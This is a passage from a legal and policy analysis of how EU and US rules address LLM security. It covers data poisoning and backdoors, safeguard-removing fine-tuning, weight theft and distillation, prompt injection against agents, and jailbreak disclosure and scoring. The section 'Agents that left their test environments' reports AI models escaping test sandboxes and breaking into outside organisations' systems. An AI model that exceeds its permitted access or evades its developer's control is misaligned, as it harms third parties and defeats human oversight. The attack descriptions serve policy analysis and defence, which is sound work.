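The remaining option is to control the consequences of a backdoor. Hu and colleagues consider monitoring what an agent does the more practical defence, for example by running its commands in an isolated environment or asking a person to confirm risky ones. This works whatever the trigger is, but it does not help with a recruitment screener whose backdoor ranks applicants higher if they mention a certain college, because the output looks like a normal list. The Joint Research Centre (2023), the European Commission's science service, expected that providers could often meet the Act's cybersecurity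 requirement through measures outside the model, but warned that compliance might not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies.

An inspector can therefore check whether a company recorded its data sources, ran a filter and limited its agent's permissions, but not whether the model is free of backdoors. A standard could narrow this gap by requiring developers to plant harmless backdoors in a test model and report how many their detectors find, though the result would apply only to the kinds of backdoor planted.

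### Who could check

The model's developer is in the best position to detect poisoning because it has the training data. The code of practice for general-purpose models covers this only briefly. The version on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page lists "checking training data for indications of tampering" as a measure against insider threats, so a developer could read it as a check on its own staff and ignore what strangers publish on the web. The chapter also gives filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure, without mentioning backdoors.

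The tampering check is part of the code's security commitment, whose limits make little sense for poisoning. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download, and it ends when a developer publishes the model's weights. Those limits suit theft, since nobody gains much by stealing what is available free. But a less capable model can still contain a backdoor, and publishing its weights passes the backdoor on to everyone who downloads them.

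Article 15 puts the duty on the vendor of the high-risk system, which usually lacks the training data and, if it rents a hosted model, the weights too. The vendor can inspect the documents and training examples it adds, and it can limit the system's tools. The summary of training content that model providers must publish would hardly help, because 250 poisoned documents would not show up in it.

An auditor without the training data also has to guess the trigger. Under the code, independent evaluators of systemic-risk models receive relevant training data and access to the model's internal calculations where appropriate. But they assess systemic risks, such as help with weapons or large-scale cyberattacks, and a backdoor that favours certain job applicants is not one of these. A developer may also do without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one it has already found safe, or if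 it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none.

The obvious solution is for the developer to search the data and give the vendor evidence of the result. The vendor would then limit the damage a backdoor could do. Article 15(5) by itself requires only the vendor to do its part.

### Where supply-chain rules stop

The catalogues cover supply chains in some detail. OWASP's LLM list includes supply-chain vulnerabilities among its ten risks. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, compares known attacks with NIST AI 100-2 and MITRE ATLAS. The NIST document has a separate category for supply-chain attacks, and ATLAS has separate techniques for compromised data, compromised models and the publication of poisoned models or datasets. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names data poisoning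 as a risk that sets AI apart from other software.

Even a vendor that follows these voluntary texts closely can miss poisoned training data. The standard precautions in a software supply chain are to list every component and check its digital signature. A valid signature proves that a model file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher trained the model on clean data.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be protected against model poisoning, which the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya defines as manipulating "pre-trained components used in training". That clearly applies to a vendor that fine-tunes a downloaded model, but a vendor that runs the same model unchanged could argue that it does no training and so is not covered. The argument should fail, because the opening sentence of the Act's paragraph covers any outsider who exploits a system's vulnerabilities,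 but a standard could remove the doubt by referring to every model a system uses.

### Fine-tuning that removes safeguards

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples. A model's refusals come from training, so more training can undo them. Zhou and colleagues treat customers who upload fine-tuning data as a separate class of attacker, who may aim to remove the safeguards or implant a new behaviour. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues whose title states that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". For example, a recruitment vendor might train its model on past shortlists and find that it no longer refuses to rank applicants by age.

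In that case Article 15(5) offers little protection, because there is no outsider and no attack. The vendor would have to catch the problem while meeting its general duties on risk management and accuracy. If a customer removes the safeguards on purpose, the model's developer is best able to prevent it, but Article 15 binds the developer only if it also provides the high-risk system.

Kiribuchi and colleagues found no matching entry for adversarial fine-tuning in either of two catalogues, NIST AI 100-2 and MITRE ATLAS. The code of practice, however, mentions it twice, requiring safeguards that are sufficiently robust against "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking" and evaluations that test this. This fits Gardhouse and colleagues' broader observation that the Act itself has relatively little on malicious misuse, while the code requires extensive precautions.

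Compliance is also easier to verify than with a backdoor, because the tester knows what to look for. A tester can fine-tune the model on a set of harmful examples and count its refusals before and after. The test gives little assurance once a developer has published the weights, because anyone can then fine-tune a private copy without supervision. One of the code's suggestions is to withhold the weights at first.

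### Three ways to take a model

The most direct way to copy a model is to steal its weights. A thief who has all the weights can run the model without paying its developer and remove its safeguards by fine-tuning.

A customer can also reconstruct part of a model through its interface. The last layer of an LLM turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the interface returns these scores in enough detail, the customer can calculate properties of that layer, including some of its weights. The rest of the model stays hidden, and the developer can make the attack harder by returning only text.

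In distillation, a company asks a capable model many questions and trains a new model on the answers, without taking the original model's weights. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The terminology is not settled. Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls distillation attacks on Google's Gemini "extraction attempts".

| Method | What the copier needs | What the copier gets | Position under the AI Act's rules for systemic-risk models |
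|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Access to the developer's servers, or an insider | The complete model | Explicitly covered, with detailed measures in the code |
| Extraction through the interface | Detailed output, such as token scores | Part of the weights | Probably covered as a leak of weights |
| Distillation | Very many answers | A new model with similar abilities | No specific measure |

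Article 55(1)(d), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115* explains that this protection should take account of leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets.

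The code turns this into steps an inspector can check. Signatories commit to keeping a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypting the weights with at least 256-bit security, and requiring multi-factor authentication for access. They also commit to reviewing who has access at least every six months and running background checks on staff who might obtain the weights. A signatory may replace most of these measures with others that achieve the same objective.

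Weight theft therefore comes closer than any other attack in this section to passing all five tests of coverage. The law requires protection, the duty already applies, and much of the protection is verifiable. The main weakness is that the duty binds only providers of systemic-risk models, and the code exempts models weaker than a downloadable one, an exemption that covers more models as open models improve. Signatories also choose which kinds of attacker they aim to withstand, although these must include outside groups and insiders.

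The code is less clear about model extraction through the interface. It requires signatories to harden interfaces "with access to model parameters" and mentions limiting the rate of output. That wording could cover the customer interface, but the surrounding measures concern staff and software inside the company. NIST AI 100-2 and MITRE ATLAS both list model extraction by name.

### Why distillation is harder to regulate

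On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek of organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024. They accuse Moonshot of taking millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT, and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The advisory describes fraudulent accounts, resellers that hide where requests come from, and prompts that get a model to write out reasoning its provider keeps hidden.

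The agencies state that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's request for comment. The Associated Press (2026) reported that China rejected the claims the next day.

China had already answered a similar accusation after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The second point is not in dispute, and the advisory itself recognises distillation as a legitimate and useful technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The disagreement is about whose model supplied the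 answers and whether the company that collected them used deception.

No law draws that line clearly. In Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), a Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance explains that American companies lobbied governments instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law has a clear, usable definition of distillation. The companies' main legal protection is their terms of service, which restrict customers' use of a model's answers to build a competitor. These terms are hard to enforce against a customer who signs up under a false name, buys through a reseller and lives in another country.

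Article 55(1)(d) might cover part of the conduct. A company that opens accounts fraudulently arguably gains "unauthorised access", and a regulator could expect the developer to have ways of spotting such accounts. Distillation through a genuine account is harder to call theft of the model, since the weights never leave the developer's servers and the customer has paid for the answers. Yet the reason for protecting weights partly applies to distillation too. If a rival obtains similar abilities and leaves out the safeguards, the danger to the public may be much the same whichever way it copied the model.

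A broad ban would prohibit much ordinary work. Hu and colleagues, for example, used Claude to write training documents for their own models. A workable rule would have to depend on the scale of the collection, its purpose or the use of false identities. Only the use of false identities is easy to define, and even then the developer has to connect thousands of accounts whose requests each resemble a normal customer's.

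As one remedy, the advisory suggests that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Altering the answers would also violate service integrity.

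## Systems and stages of development that the rules do not reach

The AI Act requires only providers of systemic-risk models to protect their models' weights, and only providers of high-risk systems to make those systems withstand hidden instructions. Other laws have similar limits. Coverage can depend on a product's purpose, how much computing it took to train the model, whether customers install the product or open it in a browser, and whether anyone outside the developer's company uses it. These limits often have little to do with how much damage an attack could do.

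### Assistants that are not high-risk

The high-risk category covers AI in products subject to certain EU safety laws, and particular uses in eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, and that many agents are not high-risk.

Nannini and colleagues list what common business agents do and which laws apply to them. Some agents with powerful permissions are usually not high-risk:

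| Agent | Typical actions | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Ranks candidates, drafts rejection e-mails | Yes |
| Accounting | Reads invoices, triggers payments | Only if it assesses creditworthiness |
| Coding | Writes code, adds it to a shared repository, deploys it for testing | Not normally |
| Sales and marketing | Contacts customers, publishes posts, manages advertising | Not normally |

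An attacker could hide an instruction in an invoice to make an accounting agent pay the wrong account. A hijacked coding agent could add a flaw to software that thousands of people later install. Article 15 doesn't require the vendor of either agent to prevent these attacks.

The high-risk list exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and arguably a company that loses money through its own accounting software can look after itself. That argument is weaker for an e-mail assistant, because the mailbox also holds messages from clients who never agreed to the assistant's use.

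A system for a listed use can avoid the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as copying details from CVs into a table, and does not profile people. A sentence hidden in a CV could still make it record a false qualification, which a high-risk ranking system would then read. The European Commission has described its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

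### Models below the systemic-risk line

To see which models fall below the line of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, one can use a common estimate:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the line. With 120 billion parameters and the same data, it needs about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> and is above it.

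The provider of a model below the threshold has only the basic duties to document the model, disclose its training content and adopt a copyright policy, according to *Generally Speaking* (2025), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter. None of these duties requires the provider to test the model against attacks or protect its weights. If a vendor builds an e-mail assistant on such a model, neither the vendor nor the model's developer has a cybersecurity duty under the Act.

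The amount of computing used to train a model is a reasonable first guide to whether it could help someone build a weapon, but it is a poor guide to whether an assistant will leak documents, because both models in the example process instructions and data as one sequence. The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk and may consider its number of users, so a popular small model could fall under Article 55.

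These duties usually don't apply to companies that fine-tune someone else's model either. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company generally becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, which is far more than it takes to remove a model's safeguards.

### Online services under the Cyber Resilience Act

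The Cyber Resilience Act could fill part of this gap because it applies to software whether or not it is high-risk. But the law covers products, and a service that customers only open in a browser generally does not count as a product. It covers processing on remote servers only if the product needs that processing for one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the server software or had it designed.

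For an e-mail assistant, this leads to three different answers:

- If customers use the assistant only through a website, it is outside the law.
- If the vendor sells a desktop app that depends on the vendor's own servers, both the app and the server software are inside.
- If those servers call a model rented from an AI developer, the model itself is probably outside, because the vendor neither designed nor commissioned it.

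The same hidden instruction could therefore reach the same mailbox in all three cases, but the vendor's duties would depend on whether the customer had installed anything. The EU left many online services to NIS2, a separate directive on the security of important organisations.

Nannini and colleagues note that the Cyber Resilience Act becomes relevant when a coding agent's code goes into products with digital elements. The manufacturer is then responsible for the finished product, including any flaw that a hijacked agent put in it.

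### Openly released systems and models

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. A separate exemption frees providers of open models without systemic risk from supplying most of the technical documentation, but the duties on copyright and the training summary still apply. The Cyber Resilience Act likewise excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

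These exemptions make sense for volunteers who publish code, because they cannot know who will use it or for what. The law instead places the duties on companies that build products from the code. That works if a vendor uses an open model in a recruitment screener, since the finished system is high-risk.

The rules do not reach a small firm that downloads an open-source agent and connects it to its own mailbox. There is no vendor, the use is not high-risk, and the agent's publisher has no security duty under either law. Even if the publisher fixes a flaw, it cannot make the firm install the new version.

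### How much harm the frontier rules require

Rules for the most capable models bind their developers whatever product a customer builds, but they focus on very large harms. The EU code of practice requires signatories to assess four specified systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** a model helps someone cause harm with such weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
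- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model is used to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The AI Act limits that term to risks that come from the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale.

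California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must assess "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also uses a $1 billion figure.

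Suppose a hidden instruction makes an AI office assistant send a law firm's files on a planned merger to an outsider, and the firm loses $20 million. Nobody is hurt, and even if leaked files count as lost property, the loss is 2% of California's $1 billion threshold. The EU code's "cyber offence" category covers models that help attackers, but here the model is the target. "Loss of control" does not fit well either, because the firm can switch the assistant off. The attack therefore falls outside both sets of rules, although it could ruin a small firm.

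The best argument for treating prompt injection as a source of systemic risk is that thousands of products share the same model and the same weakness. If one planted message worked against 50,000 mailboxes, the harm could spread at scale, which is part of the EU's definition of systemic risk. The provider makes the first assessment and could accept this argument, but the four specified risks do not require it to.

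The state laws also face political opposition. A December 2025 executive order directed the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not itself overturn SB 53 or the RAISE Act. That would take a court ruling, an act of Congress, or a decision by the states themselves.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* (Dempsey) mentions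 reports of similar behaviour at other leading developers, involving tens of thousands of incidents by one account.

American officials turned to general laws as well as AI rules. According to Dempsey, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records and wrote that it might have broken laws including consumer protection and data-privacy statutes. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September.

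Conduct like this can fall under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control, but only if the possible harm reaches the law's threshold. The law also expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use. A break-in that did little damage could therefore still matter as a warning, because an agent that escapes once might do far more harm the next time.

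The European Commission also began by asking for information. By August it had written to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, maintained on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026).

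In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but it would first have to establish that the Act applies to the tests.

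### Do the research exemptions cover the tests?

The argument against the Commission rests mainly on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market or a system into service. Read literally, this exclusion covers tests of unreleased models.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). If OpenAI's research model did not yet meet that definition, the duties in Article 55 did not yet apply, however capable the model was.

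Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* describes as a temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval, that gathers data and verifies compliance. An agent's accidental escape fits that description poorly, even though the agent inside Hugging Face's systems was acting in the real world.

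Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this exemption is narrow because the Act treats product research separately. To distinguish the two, Pistillo turns to EU chemicals law, where scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and product research aims to develop or improve a product.

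By that standard, a small model built to study one kind of failure would be exempt, but a model meant to improve the developer's next commercial product would not. An agent that reached outside systems was also hardly under controlled conditions. But a court would not have to follow this comparison, and Pistillo also notes that EU data protection law defines scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development.

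Even if no exemption holds, the Act must still apply in the first place, and Recital 97 is one way it could. Under the recital, a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An agent is such a system, so regular use by the developer's staff could trigger the duties even without a public release. Such use can last a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

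This route has two weaknesses. "Putting into service" for a company's own use means use in the EU, so work done only in an American office might not count. Recital 97 also excludes purely internal processes if they are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* concludes that the Act generally does not apply to internal use that meets both conditions. A model that helps build its successor might fail the first condition, but it is unclear how direct the link to a product must be.

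The stronger argument is that the tests were part of a model's development. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. According to Arnold & Porter, the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, in which the model learns from its main body of data. If the research model came from the same run as a model that OpenAI had already released, the Commission could treat the tests as part of the released model's development. If it came from a new run and OpenAI never released it, this argument would not work.

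The lifecycle argument fits the approach Stanciuc reports, under which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It also avoids an odd result. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, and developers do much of this before release. If Article 2(8) excluded all such work, the Act would require potentially dangerous tests but not regulate how developers contain them.

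A broad exemption could also leave a company's most capable internal systems unregulated while the Act applied to weaker ones, as Pistillo points out. This is a good reason to change the law, but a court cannot ignore the words of Article 2(8) just because the result is inconvenient. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by mentioning internal use expressly, as California did. The scope of incident reporting is also uncertain. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents might not be.

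### When the harm starts with the model

Even if the Act covers internal tests, the Commission has to identify a duty that the developer broke. Article 15(5) does not provide one, because a developer's own agent is not a third party attacking the developer's system. The agent was an unauthorised outsider to Hugging Face, but the article would have required protection against it only for a high-risk AI system, and hosting models does not by itself make a sharing platform such a system.

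The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 also addresses a different problem, since it protects the model and the servers it runs on. The code of practice does treat the model itself as a possible insider threat. It requires signatories to run models in isolated environments (sandboxes) to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights outside. Sandboxing could also stop an agent from breaking into another company, but the measure's stated purpose is to protect the weights.

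The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is the closest match. Loss of control and cyber offence both concern what a model might do, whether or not an outsider instructed it. A developer that tests an agent with strong hacking skills can reasonably be expected to consider that it might escape. To show a breach of this duty, the Commission would have to prove only that the developer had not properly assessed or reduced a systemic risk, not that the damage at Hugging Face was itself systemic.

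This duty does not help with ordinary products. If an accounting agent misunderstands its task and pays the wrong account, the customer loses as much money as in an attack, but Article 15(5) does not apply because nobody attacked the agent. The robustness rule in Article 15(4) covers errors without an attacker, but only in high-risk systems.

The precautions are also largely the same whether an outsider hijacks an agent or the agent exceeds its task on its own. In both cases, the developer can limit the damage by restricting the agent's network access and the passwords it can use. A rule on containment would not have to distinguish between the two causes, and it could apply during testing as well as after release. Constantin reports that the Commission already asks about security in its information requests, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

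## Whether a model flaw counts as a vulnerability that must be reported

The software industry has a settled routine for handling newly discovered security flaws, but it works for only some LLM flaws. The main legal reporting duties in the EU and California mostly begin when someone exploits a flaw or harm occurs, so a developer there does not have to report a jailbreak just because it works.

### The routine for ordinary software

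Suppose a researcher finds that a program lets strangers read private files and reports this to the supplier. The supplier confirms the flaw and prepares a patch. An organisation authorised to number vulnerabilities, often the supplier itself, gives the flaw an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. The record names the affected product and usually its versions, and classifies the cause using CWE, MITRE's list of weakness types. Many flaws also get a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Customers can check whether they run an affected version and install the patch.

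GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track problems, used this routine for an LLM flaw. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private entry in a project's problem list, and a researcher reported this through GitLab's bug bounty, which pays for such reports. The record, CVE-2024-3303, appears in GCVE's *CWE-1427* listing and gives 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 as the first safe versions. A supplier like GitLab can change what the model may read or where its answers go, even if the model still follows planted text.

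A jailbreak that works on models from four developers fits the routine for reporting vulnerabilities less well, because each developer has to find its own fix. The same prompt can also work once and fail the next time.

A fix can also be partial. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic then trained a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, and it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier is a real improvement, but customers still do not have a version free of the flaw.

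The hardest case is the underlying tendency to follow instructions planted in a model's input. All current LLMs have this tendency, and no patch removes it. Filters do not solve the problem either. Resilient Cyber cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

| Flaw | One product? | Reproducible? | Fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
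| Prompt injection that leaks data from GitLab | Yes | Well enough for GitLab to confirm it | Yes, in new versions |
| Jailbreak that works on four developers' models | No | Not always | Partial, and separate for each developer |
| Tendency to obey planted text | No, all current LLMs | Unpredictable | None |

### How CVE and CWE treat LLM flaws in 2026

The official rules depend less on these premises than the table suggests. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, forbid refusing an identifier solely because a flaw involves AI. They recommend assigning one whether or not a fix exists, and they call for reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, which need not be an attack that works every time. However, under these rules a vulnerability is an instance of a weakness in a product, and the record must name at least one product that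 is or may be affected. Models' general tendency to obey planted text therefore cannot have its own identifier.

Another rule is a greater obstacle to counting jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. Under it, the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A classifier that catches most harmful requests is clearly an imperfect detector. It is less clear whether the rule covers a jailbreak that defeats a model's trained refusals, since a refusal is not obviously a form of detection.

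When several insecure products depend on the same component, the CVE Program gives each product its own identifier if there is a secure way to use the component, and otherwise assigns one identifier to cover them all. A secure way arguably exists for an office agent, because the vendor can limit its tools. It arguably doesn't exist for a CV screener, so the rule suggests a single identifier for the underlying model in that case.

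Suppliers usually decide first whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy, and generally doesn't reserve identifiers for flaws on its own servers. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, has an identifier even though Microsoft hosts Copilot itself, and Hive Security gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. If a supplier refuses an identifier for a flaw that is already public, a higher body in the CVE Program must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, have another organisation assign one.

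MITRE's CWE list has included prompt injection, as CWE-1427, since version 4.16 in November 2024. Outside contributors submitted proposals in March and August 2023, according to the entry's history as reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. After the update of 28 October 2026, CIRCL's page listed only 32 vulnerabilities under the entry. The real number is probably higher, because many records classify LLM flaws under older types of injection.

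The entry attributes the weakness to how a product constructs its prompts. This makes the application's vendor responsible, although the underlying weakness is in the model. Some LLM risks have no entry. Singh and colleagues found no direct CWE equivalent for misinformation, which is on OWASP's LLM list.

A CVE working group on AI has drafted a playbook on when AI-related flaws should get CVE identifiers. It covers prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. According to minutes of the CVE Board, the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

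### Which reports AI vendors accept

Researchers usually report a flaw to the vendor before it reaches any catalogue. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined what kinds of reports 264 AI vendors were willing to receive. They took the vendors from product lists in nine AI categories published by the market research company Gartner, then searched bug bounty platforms, company websites and search engines for disclosure policies. They found a policy or security contact for 168 vendors. The other 96 (36%) had no public reporting channel.

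Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers sorted each policy's statements by type of flaw and used archived versions to trace changes from 2018 to August 2025. The table shows how many times the policies placed selected types of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
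| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Although the numbers are small, they show a clear pattern: vendors accept flaws that expose data or their own intellectual property, and mostly reject flaws that consist of what the model writes. Eight vendors justified exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven by arguing that the model was behaving as expected. Five mentioned poor reproducibility, and only two argued that they could not patch the flaw. Google excluded jailbreaks partly on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is reasonable if a user gets a chatbot to swear, but not if the user gets help with a weapon that could harm other people.

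Vendors sometimes fix AI flaws that their policies don't cover. The vendor of the coding tool Cursor had no AI rules in its policy, but it patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code.

Vendors responded to some attacks much faster than others. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor declared such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Piao and colleagues conclude that the delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which became widely discussed only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Seven vendors changed their AI rules in 2023, and at least twenty did in 2024.

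But the evidence for the shorter delay is weaker than for model extraction. The study's main example is a note on prompt injection by the software company Asana, which the study dates to both March 2020 and June 2020. Neither date is plausible, because the term "prompt injection" came into use only in 2022. Quick responses were also often refusals, as the figures for jailbreaking show.

Some channels for reporting jailbreaks have opened since. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI accept reports only from approved researchers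 who sign a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The Fable 5 case also showed why a shared measure of severity matters. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 because of the reported jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended access worldwide. Anthropic found in its own tests that several less capable models could reproduce the same results, but no agreed scale existed for judging how much that mattered.

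Anthropic then published a draft scale that it had developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and how few attempts an attack needs.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can obtain the technique.

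*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS.

Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak can become less severe without anyone fixing it. IT Brief New Zealand reports Anthropic's example of a software flaw that would have been very valuable to attackers before it was published. A jailbreak that got a model to find the same flaw today would give attackers no new capability, because scanners and existing models can already find it. This approach makes sense for measuring misuse, but not for a prompt injection that steals a company's files, because the company's loss is the same whatever other models can do.

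Resilient Cyber adds that severity depends on the deployment, since the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to live systems than in a customer-service chat. CVSS base scores do not account for such differences. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA replaced patching rules based on these scores with rules that take into account whether attackers already exploit the flaw and whether they can reach the system.

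### What triggers a legal duty to report

The Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules use the concept of a vulnerability most directly, defines one as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" should cover a model's tendency to follow planted text, even if a vendor argues that the model works as designed. But *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) points out that a flaw that a vendor finds, rates and decides not to fix triggers no report until an attacker exploits it. The law's duty to deal with known vulnerabilities does not apply yet.

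Other reporting duties depend mainly on harm. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A hidden sentence that makes a model rank one applicant's CV higher would count only if the distorted ranking broke such a rule, such as the ban on discrimination.

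| Duty | Trigger | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident in a product | 24 hours |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure |
| AI Act and code of practice, systemic-risk models | Serious incident; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the outcome |
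| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |

The duty for high-risk systems will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027. The duties for systemic-risk models and those under the Cyber Resilience Act, the GDPR and SB 53 already apply to the companies they cover.

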